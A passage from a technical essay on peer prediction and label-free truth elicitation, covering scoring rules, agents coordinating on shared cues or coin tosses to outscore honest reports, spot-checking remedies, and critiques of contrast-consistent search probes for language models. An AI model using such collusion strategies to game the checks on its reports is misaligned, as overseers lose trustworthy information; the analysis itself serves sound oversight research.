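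Zheng and colleagues proved that the exception is unavoidable unless the designer has information that distinguishes the labels. Suppose the designer thinks two worlds are possible. In the first, an agent and its peer are both right 80% of the time. In the second, the peer is right 80% of the time but the agent only 20%. An honest agent in the second world produces the same table of reports as an agent who reverses every answer in the first, and vice versa. Payments depend only on reports, so if honesty earns more than reversal in the first world, it earns less in the second, and no payment rule can make honesty strictly best in both.

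Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out the second world by assumption, and under their rule an agent who reverses its reports alone loses money. Two agents who both reverse their reports earn as much as two honest agents. But when 90% of facts are "yes", joint reversal lowers the share of "yes" reports from 74% to 26%, so a designer who knows which answer is more common can correct the reversal.

A designer may also want agents to report something other than their signals, such as an estimate based on them. Zheng and colleagues studied two agents whose signals are independent once the true answer is fixed, and a designer who is unsure how accurate the agents are. They found that in this setting, rules that pay for each report separately, as correlated agreement does, cannot make honesty strictly best when the designer asks for a partial summary of an agent's beliefs, such as the average value it expects.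 The designer essentially has to ask for the agent's full set of probabilities or something equivalent.

### What the guarantee depends on

First, the agents' signals must be related. If a peer's signal is unrelated to the agent's, every strategy earns zero on average. Honest reporting then does as well as any other strategy, but an agent who has to work to get a signal would be better off guessing.

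With three or more answers, the determinant can be zero even when the signals are related. In an example from Kong's later paper, the three answers might be "good", "bad" and "unsure". An agent who sees "good" believes its peer saw "good" with probability 1/2, "bad" with probability 1/6 and "unsure" with probability 1/3. An agent who sees "bad" swaps the probabilities for "good" and "bad". An agent who sees "unsure" thinks all three equally likely, which is the average of the other two beliefs. That makes the determinant zero, so honest agents earn no more than agents who always say "good". An answer that nobody observes has the same effect, because it leaves a row of zeros in the table.

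Kong proved that every exact measure based on a fixed number of questions has this weakness when both agents choose from the same set of three or more answers. If their answer sets differ in size, such as five stars for one and yes/no for the other, the agent with the larger set must always earn zero on average.

The same paper offers a four-question payment that avoids these problems but protects against fewer kinds of misreporting. It is positive on average whenever honest agents' signals are related, and agents cannot gain by relabelling, by ignoring their signals, or by mixing the two at random. But they can sometimes gain by merging answers. In one of Kong's examples, an agent raises its average payment from 1/12 to 1/9 by reporting its first and third answers as the same answer.

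The questions also have to be *exchangeable*, meaning that before looking, an agent has no reason to expect different answers from different questions. Suppose an agent can tell that one question comes from a group where 90% of facts are "yes", and that the designer will compare it with a question from a group where 50% are. After seeing "no", the agent scores 0.38 − 0.50 = −0.12 on average for reporting "no" and 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 for reporting "yes", so it again has an incentive to hide a surprising observation.

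Kong's proof assumes that each agent uses the same strategy on every question. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) studies what happens when agents see the whole batch before answering, as a student with a pile of essays to grade might. Suppose two agents always see the fact correctly, half the facts are "yes", and there are four questions. Honest agents earn 1/4 on average, because each pair of questions pays only if its two facts differ. If both agents ignore the questions and answer "yes, no, yes, no", they always earn 1.

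Frongillo proved that if an agent's peers each use one strategy throughout, honesty is still a best reply, even compared with strategies that plan the whole batch at once. For example, a grader who wants to avoid failing everyone gains nothing by balancing the grades. But honesty is no longer best against every peer, or the most profitable strategy for a group. Frongillo also notes that even the best-reply result generally fails when signals are numbers and agents must round them to a few possible reports.

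Kong's design shuffles the questions separately for each agent. Two agents who both answer "yes, no, yes, no" would earn zero on average, because their answers to the same question are no longer correlated. Shnayder and colleagues proved that, for mechanisms such as correlated agreement, a random order makes any mixture of strategies across questions equivalent to using a single strategy on every question.

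Random order doesn't help if the agents can recognise the questions and have agreed on answers beforehand. Suppose they toss a coin for each question and both report the result. They always match on the same question and match half the time on different ones, so the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule gives them a score of 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honest reports. Their squared determinant is 0.0625, nearly eight times the value for honest reports. Anything else that both agents can see, and that the designer did not mean to ask about, can replace the coin.

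### Agents who learn from their payments

These results show which strategies score highest, but not whether agents will find them. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied two agents who answer a long series of yes/no questions. On each question, an agent can report its signal honestly, report the opposite, always say "yes" or always say "no". It gains 1 point if its report matches the peer's report on the current question, and loses 1 point if its report matches the peer's report on the previous question.

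A common minimum standard for a learning method is *no regret*, which means that in the long run the method earns about as much per round as the best single option would have. Feng and colleagues proved that for any payment rule that looks back over a fixed number of rounds, there are no-regret methods under which the agents never become honest. The agents can settle in advance on a list of answers that don't depend on the questions.

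The result is better for agents who keep a running total of what each option would have earned and favour options with higher totals. The total for "always yes" stays between −1 and 1, because each "yes" from the peer adds 1 in that round and subtracts 1 in the next. The totals for honesty and reversal are always equal and opposite, so at least one of them is zero or higher. If both agents lean towards honesty, its total rises by an average of 0.18 a round for the 80% agents at even odds, which makes them lean further. If one leans towards honesty and the other towards reversal, both lose money until one of them changes. Feng and colleagues proved that the agents eventually both settle on honesty or both settle on reversal.

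The proof applies to two agents who know what every option would have earned. It also requires each kind of match to be more common than each kind of mismatch. The 90% example fails this requirement because both agents see "no" on 10% of questions, while each kind of mismatch occurs on 16%.

The revised paper corrects an error that Sergey Alexeev pointed out in the original theorem. It adds the condition that as one option pulls ahead, the chance of choosing another must fall quickly enough. The standard method of weighting options exponentially by their totals satisfies this condition. Without it, the probability of choosing the winning option still approaches one, but the agents might never stop occasionally choosing other options.

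The paper's simulations add little support. The signals in the code did not meet the theorem's requirement, and the measure of success counted agents who had settled on the same constant answer as successes. The proof is better evidence, and it fits Frongillo, Kash and Monroe's finding that constant answers are unstable under the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule.

### Honest reports can be wrong

Suppose two honest agents are each right only 20% of the time, with independent errors. Their answers match 68% of the time, because they are usually both wrong. Every scoring rule in this section gives them the same score as agents who are right 80% of the time.

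With an extra assumption, the scores do say something about accuracy. Kong supposes that the agents' signals are independent once the true answer is fixed, and measures an agent's quality by the squared determinant of its table with the truth. If at least three agents have non-zero quality, the differences between their average payments are proportional to the differences in their quality. In the even-odds case, the determinant of an agent's table with the truth is 0.15 for an agent who is right 80% of the time and 0.20 for one who is right 90% of the time. The determinant between two agents is the product of these numbers divided by 0.25. Two 80% agents get 0.15 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.09, as before, and a 90% agent paired with an 80% agent gets 0.12. The better agent earns more, although nobody has checked an answer. (An agent who is wrong 90% of the time would earn just as much.)

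The ranking depends on the assumption that agents make mistakes independently. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time and make the same mistakes, while a third is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. The determinant between the first two is 0.25, the highest possible for yes/no questions. If each agent's score is the sum of its squared determinants with its two peers, the two that share mistakes each score 0.077 and the more accurate one scores 0.029.

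## When the agents share an easier signal than the truth

The agents have to arrange a coin toss beforehand and then recognise each question to coordinate on it. They can usually coordinate more easily on a feature of the questions themselves. For example, students who grade essays can see at a glance how long each one is, and if they all give long essays high marks, they will agree almost perfectly without reading any.

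Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, turned this into a general objection to peer prediction. They argue that the mechanisms that defeat constant answers rely on each agent seeing only one signal per question. In their model, an agent can see both the signal the designer wants, which is noisy and takes effort to get, and a cue that takes no effort to observe, such as an essay's length or a restaurant's decor. They analyse the extreme case, in which all agents read the cue identically and it is unrelated to the right answer, and say their results extend to cues that are partly related to the answer.

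### The cue outscores the truth

Take the two 80% agents at even odds again, and suppose each question also has an irrelevant cue, such as whether it contains an even number of words. The cue is "yes" for half the questions, and both agents always read it correctly.

| What both agents report | Accuracy | Mutual information | Same-question minus different-question matches | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
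| Their reading of the fact | 80% | 0.096 bits | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| The cue | 50% | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.25 |

All three scores are higher for the cue, although answering from it is no more accurate than guessing. Shuffling the questions does not help, because the cue is part of the question. The data processing inequality does not help either, because it shows only that agents cannot gain by garbling a signal they have, and these agents gain by looking at a different one.

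Making the agents more accurate would not solve the problem. Even agents who never made a mistake would only score the same as agents who reported the cue. If 90% of the facts were "yes", the perfectly accurate agents would score 0.18, while those reporting the cue would score 0.50, because these rules reward varied answers as well as agreement.

Gao and colleagues prove that a better scoring rule cannot fix this. They consider *universal* mechanisms, which work for any group of three or more agents and do not require the designer to know how the signals are distributed. If a cue that takes no effort to observe has exactly the same distribution as a signal that agents would report honestly in equilibrium, reports of the cue look just like honest reports and must earn the same on average. But agents who use the cue save the effort of getting the signal. So for every universal mechanism, there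 is a situation in which all the agents are better off reporting a cue than reporting honestly.

The theorem does not mean that a cue always wins. Shnayder and colleagues reply that under correlated agreement, agents cannot raise their payments by switching to a cue if the intended signal scores higher than any available alternative. The difference in payment must also cover the effort that a cue would save. To check these conditions, the designer would have to know the alternatives, which in Shnayder and colleagues' examples include the average number of syllables per word, the number of kittens in a picture and the colour of its top-left pixel.

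### Output agreement collects common knowledge

*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) gives a more general result about what agents will report under output agreement. In its example, two players label a picture of a woodcock. A player who recognises the species may still type "bird", because the other might not recognise it.

Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Waggoner and Chen prove that, for any question, it is a strict equilibrium for both players to give the answer that would be correct if they had only their common knowledge. Each player can work out what the other will say, so their answers always match, and a player who gave any other answer would earn less. The same argument applies to any other report the players can work out from common knowledge, including one based on an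 obvious cue that is unrelated to the question.

They also prove that no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium that uses more specific knowledge without assuming something about what the agents know. If one agent can tell woodcocks from other birds and the other cannot, the second agent's reports provide no way to check whether the first is right about the species. The multi-question rules avoid this problem by assuming that the agents' signals are related.

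Players who reason about each other may do even worse than they would by relying on common knowledge alone. In an example from the paper, the right answer is "yes" in state 1 (40% probability) and "no" in states 2 (35%) and 3 (25%). Amanda can tell only whether the state is 1, and Ben can tell only whether it is 3. Both want their answers to match.

Amanda always knows the right answer. When the state is 1 or 2, Ben thinks "yes" is slightly more likely (40/75, or 53%), so an honest Ben says "yes" in states 1 and 2 and "no" in state 3. When Amanda knows the answer is "no", she thinks the state is probably 2 (35/60, or 58%), so she expects Ben to say "yes" and says it too. Ben's best reply is then to say "yes" every time. Their shared answer is wrong 60% of the time, including in state 3, when both know it is wrong. Waggoner and Chen describe how to extend the example so that the final answer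 is almost always wrong. The result is better when players estimate an average and lose money in proportion to the squared distance between their estimates, because the same back-and-forth reasoning then leads to the common-knowledge answer.

### From agents to probes and training runs

A shared cue is the game-theoretic version of a salient feature other than truth. Agents who report it can earn a high peer-prediction score, just as party leaning met the consistency conditions. Swapping the labels does not help here either, because the cue is unrelated to the truth and reversing every report would still leave the agents at 50% accuracy.

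The analogy is loose because the agents in these theorems choose whichever strategy pays most, while a method for fitting a probe doesn't compare strategies. The feature it finds depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to reach some solutions before others that fit equally well. A probe could therefore learn a cue that scores no better than truth, or learn truth when a cue would score better. Effort has no exact counterpart either, though a feature that the model represents strongly does, in a sense, take less effort to find.

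Reinforcement learning is closer to the game because rewards drive it, but the outcome also depends on where training starts. Suppose an agent's peer reports the cue on a random share *x* of questions and its honest reading on the rest. Under the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule, reporting the cue scores 0.50*x* on average and honesty scores 0.18(1 − *x*), because the cue and the fact are unrelated. Reporting the cue therefore scores higher once *x* exceeds about 26%. If training simply moved towards whichever report currently scored higher, a pair of models would become honest if it began below that share and end up reporting the cue if it began above it.

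Frongillo and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared mechanisms by the range of starting points from which learning agents reach each equilibrium. In that study, honesty was more robust under multi-question rules than under output agreement, but the agents chose from a short list of strategies, such as answering honestly or always giving the same answer. Frongillo and colleagues also mention that graders might go by the first word of an essay. They call this a well-known issue and leave it out of their own analysis.

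People may also struggle to settle on the same cue when there are many. Copies of one model presumably would not, because they respond to the same features without coordinating.

### Checking some of the answers

The most direct remedy is to compare a random sample of answers with ground truth, or at least with a trusted person's judgement. The designer can do this without knowing what the cue is, but must still choose how to pay for the unchecked answers, either by peer prediction or with a flat fee. Gao and colleagues found that a flat fee works better, even though peer prediction uses more information.

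Suppose the trusted judgements are always right, honest effort costs an agent 0.03 per question, and the designer scores checked answers by the same-question minus different-question rule. On a checked question, an honest agent earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on average, and an agent who reports the cue earns 0. If the designer checks a share *p* of answers and pays a flat fee for the rest, honesty is worthwhile when 0.30*p* exceeds 0.03, so checking just over 10% of answers is enough, whatever the other agents do.

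If the designer instead uses the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule for the unchecked answers, each agent earns 0.30*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*) − 0.03 when the group is honest and 0.50(1 − *p*) when the group reports the cue. Honesty pays more only if the designer checks over 56% of answers. Multiplying all the payments by ten would lower this threshold to 52%, compared with 1% under the flat fee, because it would also multiply the reward for coordinating on the cue.

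Gao and colleagues prove that the flat fee never needs more checks than peer prediction if reporting the cue is an equilibrium that pays at least as well as honesty when there are no checks or effort costs. They show that when the cue takes each possible value equally often, this condition holds for every universal mechanism they knew of, including correlated agreement and the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum. They had also used a flat-fee scheme to grade student work in a large class over three years, and report that it worked well.

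The comparison holds peer prediction to a strict standard, since it requires honesty to earn more than any other equilibrium. In the example, honesty is an equilibrium even without checks. An agent whose peers are honest earns 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15 by being honest and nothing by reporting the cue. If a designer has good reason to think that agents will start out honest and stay that way, peer prediction may need very few checks.

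Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that combines the two methods differently. It arranges students in layers and rewards the top layer using trusted judgements and the layers below using peer prediction. If the top students have enough reason to be honest, so does each layer below them in turn, and honesty is the only equilibrium. Every student has to know which layer they are in.

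All these schemes need some questions that a trusted person can answer. Agents must not be able to tell which questions those are, or they can answer them honestly and use the cue on the others. Honest effort must also beat the cue on the checked questions by enough to justify the extra work. An agent who is right 80% of the time would do better to report a cue that matches the truth 90% of the time, and the designer would probably prefer that too.

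### Paying only for what the cue leaves out

A designer who knows the cue can remove its advantage without any ground truth. In the worked example, the designer would split the questions into a "yes" cue group and a "no" cue group, and score each group separately. Agents who report the cue then give the same answer throughout each group, so they score zero, while honest agents still score 0.18.

This is called *conditioning* on the cue, and it rewards only the information that remains once the cue is known. It also lowers the honest score when the cue is related to the truth. If the cue matches the fact 90% of the time, nine tenths of the facts within each group are the same, and the honest score falls from 0.18 to about 0.065. If the designer conditions on the wrong cue, agents who share a different one still score 0.50.

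*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to written reviews, where the cue is a synopsis such as a paper's abstract. A language model is given the synopsis and one reviewer's report, and the reviewer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a second reviewer's report. A reviewer who only restates the abstract adds nothing to the prediction and, in the ideal case, scores no more than one who writes nothing. Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's predictions are accurate enough, an assumption they call strong. They also assume that the other reviewer is careful and honest. The designer has to supply the synopsis, and reviewers who share a shallow cue that is not in it can still use that cue to raise their scores.

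Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, try to get the cue from the agents. They ask which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida. Someone who knows the answer can probably also predict the popular guess, and the paper assumes more generally that better-informed agents know what less-informed agents would say. Its mechanisms therefore let agents report easier readings of a question alongside their best one, and pay separately for the information each level adds to the levels below it.

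In their example, evaluators can judge an essay's length, writing and quality. Writing and quality match in 80% of essays, and length is unrelated to both. Evaluators judge length correctly every time, writing 90% of the time and quality only 70% of the time. An evaluator who judges length and writing has 1.33 bits of information about a peer's three judgements. Judging quality as well raises this to only 1.34 bits, so paying for total information gives evaluators almost no reason to judge quality.

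Conditioning on the peer's judgements of length and writing reveals the difference. An evaluator who has judged quality has 0.017 bits of information about the peer's quality judgement, compared with 0.006 bits for one who has judged only length and writing. These amounts are so small that the designer has to magnify them in the payments. The cheapest scheme that gets two of the ten evaluators to judge quality pays about 760 times as much for a unit of information about quality as for one about writing. This would also magnify any error in estimating the information about quality.

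One version of the mechanism requires the designer to know in advance which signals are easier to obtain. Another lets the designer infer this by grouping similar lists of answers and noting which ones agents describe as the easier reading. This second version's analysis assumes an unlimited number of questions, and some agents have to disclose the easier signal. If everyone presents that signal as their best judgement and reports nothing easier, the designer can't condition on it. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that their key assumption can fail if less-informed agents collude on something seemingly irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word.

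They also suggest giving some graders only 15 seconds per piece of work and paying the others for what they add to the hurried grades. Graders would then not be paid for agreeing on a cue that people in a hurry tend to use, even if the designer had never thought of it. They could still be paid for agreeing on a cue that takes longer to notice, such as a mistaken idea that only careful graders share.

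## What consistency conditions can identify inside one model

A designer with only one model cannot compare reports from separate agents, but can compare how the model treats related statements, such as a claim and its negation. Burns and colleagues based contrast-consistent search (CCS) on this comparison, and much of the later debate about label-free probes is a response to CCS.

### Contrast-consistent search

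CCS starts with unlabeled yes/no questions. Each question becomes a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the model on both texts and records its activations at the end of each. Exactly one of the two texts is true, so if the activations encode truth, that part of them should differ between the two.

They also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To hide this difference, Burns and colleagues *normalise* the two groups separately. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so both groups have the same average.

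A linear probe turns each text's normalised activations into a score, and a function called a *sigmoid* squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe gives the "Yes" text the probability *p*⁺ and the "No" text *p*⁻, the loss for that pair is

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the average loss. The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, for confidence, is zero when at least one of them is zero. Each term rules out a trivial way to minimize the other. A probe that outputs one half for everything has no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, while one that always outputs zero satisfies the confidence term but has a consistency loss of 1.

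*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that, because of the confidence term, a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always reduce its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. The CCS loss is not a proper scoring rule, which would need the correct answers to score against. At best, then, the probe shows which statements the model treats as true, but not how sure the model is.

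To answer a question, the probe averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and checks whether the result is above one half. The loss does not determine whether a high result means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide, so the reported accuracies depend on one bit of ground truth per test.

The method also requires the model to evaluate whether the text is true as it reads, not just to be capable of doing so. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear when models do this. Their main premise is that few features of a language model besides truth are likely to be consistent in this way. Early results were encouraging. The method averaged 71% accuracy across five models, 4 points better than the models' own answers.

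### Any yes/no feature of the questions scores as well as truth

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems that undermine the premise. The first concerns a probe that outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, where *h* is any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. The feature could be the correct answer, whether the question has an even number of words, or the result of a coin toss.

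- The consistency term is (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0.
- The confidence term is also 0, because one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0.
- The probe's answer is the average of *h* and 1 − (1 − *h*), which is *h*.

The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answers are exactly the chosen feature. A hundred questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, and every one of them achieves a perfect loss. (A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a real probe can only get as close to zero loss as its weights allow.)

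The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers without changing its consistency term. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, the construction replaces *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. For example, a probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has an average of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, or "yes". The new outputs are 0.1 and 0.8, with an average of 0.15, or "no". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 before the change and (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01 after it. The term stays the same in general because the number inside the square only changes sign.

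The proof requires a small change to the confidence term. The original term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so in the example it would fall from 0.2² to 0.1². Farquhar and colleagues square the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The proof's replacement only reorders these four numbers, so the term stays at 0.1². The change looks harmless because the original asymmetry served no purpose. For example, a probe forced to give every text the same probability would do best at 0.4, with no corresponding optimum at 0.6.

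Both proofs work because the loss depends only on the probe's outputs, not on what the sentences mean. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth. If CCS does find truth, it must be because a linear probe cannot express most of the other low-loss solutions, or because training reaches truth before it reaches them.

### What a linear probe can express

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that these probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them.

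With few questions, requiring the probe to be linear does little to rule out wrong labellings. If each text's activations contain at least as many numbers as there are texts, and the activations have no special relationships with each other, a linear probe can match any labelling, even one chosen by coin tosses, except "yes" to everything or "no" to everything. The normalisation rules out those two because it makes the average score, before the sigmoid, the same for the "Yes" texts as for the "No" texts, so a linear probe cannot give positive scores to all of one group and negative scores to all of the other.

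More flexible probes have no such restriction. This may help explain why Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes with an extra non-linear stage often achieved a low loss just by detecting negation, even after normalisation.

When there are many more texts than activations, a linear probe can no longer fit random labels. The labellings it can still fit mostly correspond to something the model represents along a single direction.

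Even some features that the model represents are then unsuitable. The length of a question, for example, is the same for both texts in a pair. A linear probe that reads length directly gives both texts the same probability, so its loss can't fall below 0.2. To get a lower loss, the probe has to read a combined feature, such as "a long question answered yes or a short question answered no". A model may represent some such combinations along one direction, but there is no general reason to expect this for all of them.

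Someone who agrees with one text in a pair disagrees with the other, so a feature for what one particular person believes could achieve a low loss on its own. This makes other people's beliefs more serious alternatives to truth than features such as length.

### How many features look like truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence alone cannot separate truth from other properties, such as being "true and commonly believed". For any statement, the probability that it is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not both, equals one.

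The sum is right, but the example is weaker than it looks because a probe applies the same rule to both texts in a pair. If a statement is true but few people believe it, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so the probe would output 0 for both and have a consistency loss of 1. The example works only if the probe can recognise the negated text and treat it differently. Levinstein and Herrmann's other example, "believed by most people", does not have this problem as long as most people believe either the statement or its negation.

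Adding more logical conditions would exclude some rivals. Suppose one person believes both A and C, a second believes only A, and a third believes only C. A majority believes A and a majority believes C, but only one person believes "A and C", so a check on conjunctions would exclude the majority's opinion. It would not exclude the opinion of any individual whose beliefs are consistent. Logic can rule out labellings that describe no possible world, but it can't identify which of the remaining labellings is true. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly expect the axioms of probability to exclude some properties without coming close to isolating truth.

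Collin Burns argued in 2022 that few features other than truth should satisfy the consistency conditions. He reasoned that it is useful for a model to compute whether a sentence is true, and whether people would say it is true, but seldom what one particular celebrity would think of it. A researcher could search for one consistent feature, then for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until there were no more. A small amount of extra information would then be enough to identify which of them represents truth.

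Farquhar and colleagues expect many rivals among the beliefs of other people. They doubt that new consistency conditions would rule out many of these, since a simulated person's beliefs would tend to satisfy the new conditions too. Their evidence that models contain features representing such beliefs is less direct. In their experiments, probes picked up the stated opinion of a character in the prompt, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt were the same.

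In *Discussion*, a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) nonetheless put the probability that CCS will not directly help with alignment strategies at over 95%, and the probability that consistency-based methods in general will not at 70%.

The length of the list may matter less than either side suggests. With 1,000 candidates, each of which could be reversed, about 11 well-chosen yes/no answers would identify the right one. The difficulty is getting answers to questions on which the candidates disagree. As with the human simulator, an answer key written by well-informed people cannot separate the truth from what such people believe, even if those are the only two candidates left.

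Checking which features the model uses can shorten the list without an answer key. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow this requirement from a paper by Harding, which holds that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. They compare a probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are informative, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle doesn't act on them. A test of use could eliminate features that a probe has constructed but the model doesn't use. It would not eliminate simulated beliefs, because a model can use those to predict what people will write.

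### Coherence as a short description

The CCS loss treats true and false sentences alike, but a pretrained model assigns them different probabilities. If its training text more often describes Paris as the capital of France than as the capital of Spain, the model will give the first claim a higher probability. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that these probabilities can anchor a label-free method to truth.

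They consider a list of questions and an *answer set*, which gives one answer to each. The model assigns a probability to the first answer, then to the second answer given the first, then to the third given the first two, and so on. The *coherence* of the answer set is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of the whole set, so

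coherence = log₂ P(all the answers together).

Coherence is zero or negative, and answers that the model finds more probable as a group have coherence closer to zero. The order of the questions should make no difference, although language models satisfy this only approximately. (ICM uses a closely related score, in which the model predicts each answer from all the others rather than only from the earlier ones.)

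Coherence also measures how briefly someone could write the answers down. An efficient code gives shorter codes to more probable messages. A message with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The *description length* of an answer set is therefore its coherence with the sign reversed, and the most coherent answer set has the shortest description.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two questions about sauces. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to each pair of answers:

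| | Mayo on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Other on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo on fries | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Other on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayo on both is the most coherent answer set, with a coherence of log₂ 0.30 = −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 = −2.51 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Yet mayo is not the most probable answer to either question. It has a probability of 30% for each, while mustard has 35% for burgers and ketchup has 35% for fries.

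Whether coherence gives the better answers here depends on the goal. If the correct answers were drawn from this table, mayo on both would have the best chance of being completely right, at 30% compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. But on average it would get only 30% of the answers right, compared with 35% for mustard and ketchup. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the average share of correct answers, so by that measure their most coherent answer set is not the most accurate.

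Finding the most coherent set of answers is also hard, since the number of possible sets doubles with each additional yes/no question. Qiu and colleagues use *Gibbs sampling*, which repeatedly picks a question at random and draws a new answer from the model's probabilities, given the current answers to all the other questions. In the long run, each set appears in proportion to its probability, and a temperature setting can make the most coherent sets appear even more often.

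However, the search may take a very long time to reach its long-run behavior. In the sauce example, a search that starts at mustard and ketchup never reaches mayo, because mayo on burgers has probability zero as long as the other answer is ketchup. Replacing the zeros with tiny probabilities makes the move possible but rare.

### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues' main theorems require some labelled answers. Suppose *N* questions, drawn at random from the list, have known correct answers. An answer set might do well on these by luck and badly on the rest. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the difference between its accuracy on the labelled questions and its accuracy on the whole list is at most

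√[(2*L* + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*],

where *L* is its description length in bits and *e* is about 2.718. This *uniform-convergence bound* holds for every answer set at once. It works because short descriptions are scarce. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2^*L* answer sets can have a description of *L* bits or fewer, and the fewer candidates there are, the less likely it is that one of them looks good by luck.

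A method can use the bound as a penalty, picking the answer set with the highest accuracy on the labelled questions minus the penalty. The true answers score 1 minus their own penalty, so the chosen set must score at least that much. Its accuracy on the whole list is therefore at least 1 minus the penalty for the true answers. Qiu and colleagues state a weaker guarantee, 1 minus twice that penalty. The guarantee is stronger when the pretrained model can describe the true answers more briefly.

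For example, suppose 1,000 of 5,000 yes/no questions have labels and *δ* is 1%. A model that gives every answer a probability of 50% needs 5,000 bits to encode the true answers, and the penalty is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. A model that gives each correct answer a probability of 95% needs only 370 bits, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 39%. Pretraining therefore improves the guarantee, but the bound is loose, because choosing this second model's more probable answer to each question would get all 5,000 right.

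Qiu and colleagues then ask which model gives the best guarantee, in what they call Theorem 5.5. They allow the correct answers to be uncertain, so that they come from a probability distribution over answer sets. Let *A* be the average accuracy of answer sets drawn from that distribution, and *B* the average number of bits the model needs to describe them. The theorem then says, approximately, that

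accuracy ≥ *A* − √[2 log₂(1/*δ*) / *N*] − *B* √[2 / (*N* log₂(1/*δ*))].

Only *B* depends on the model, and it is smallest when the model's probabilities match the distribution that produces the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice, since it has learned from the largest available sample. (Their printed formula has a sign error, but in a term that is the same for every model, so the conclusion stands.)

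Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes little. The theorem identifies the model that maximises a lower bound, but the method with the best lower bound may not be the most accurate. Anyone can subtract something from a valid lower bound and then find a method that is optimal for the weaker bound. The bound also concerns the worst case, and another method might do better in typical cases. They have not directly compared their method with other ways of penalising complicated answers.

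The theorem also applies only when *δ*, the permitted probability of failure, is so small that log₂(1/*δ*) is much larger than *B*. A guarantee this reliable needs a great many labels. If *B* is 370 bits, as in the example, and log₂(1/*δ*) is ten times that, even 10,000 labelled answers give a guaranteed accuracy of at most 5%. Only 9 of the 95 percentage points lost depend on the choice of model.

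Label-free methods have no labelled answers to work with, and maximise coherence alone. For this case, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture. They start from an identity that holds for any probabilities:

P(new answers | old examples) × P(old examples) = P(old examples | new answers) × P(new answers).

The old examples are those the model learned from in pretraining, and the new answers are those a method has to choose. Since the old examples are fixed, the new answers that are most probable given those examples are also the ones that best combine being probable in themselves with making the old examples probable. In this sense, the pretraining examples take the place of labels.

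Qiu and colleagues therefore conjecture that, in large samples, maximising coherence alone amounts to maximising labelled accuracy minus the penalty, provided the number of new questions is roughly comparable to the number of relevant examples in pretraining. Their supporting argument assumes that a model's total training loss rises in proportion to its errors, and that per-question averages converge as the number of questions grows. They expect both assumptions to be roughly true of language models but prove neither.

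### False answers that fit together

Qiu and colleagues address the objection that the most coherent answers might form a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has learned a lot about the world, so most false belief systems conflict with that knowledge and get low coherence. They add that better reasoners will notice less obvious conflicts.

This answer works well for falsehoods that people rarely write, but less well for common errors. Theorem 5.5 favours the model closest to the distribution of correct answers, but pretraining brings a model close to the distribution of what people write, which includes those errors.

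Suppose a model has learned about a topic from three kinds of text:

- Careful writers produced 89% of it. They answer each yes/no question correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently.
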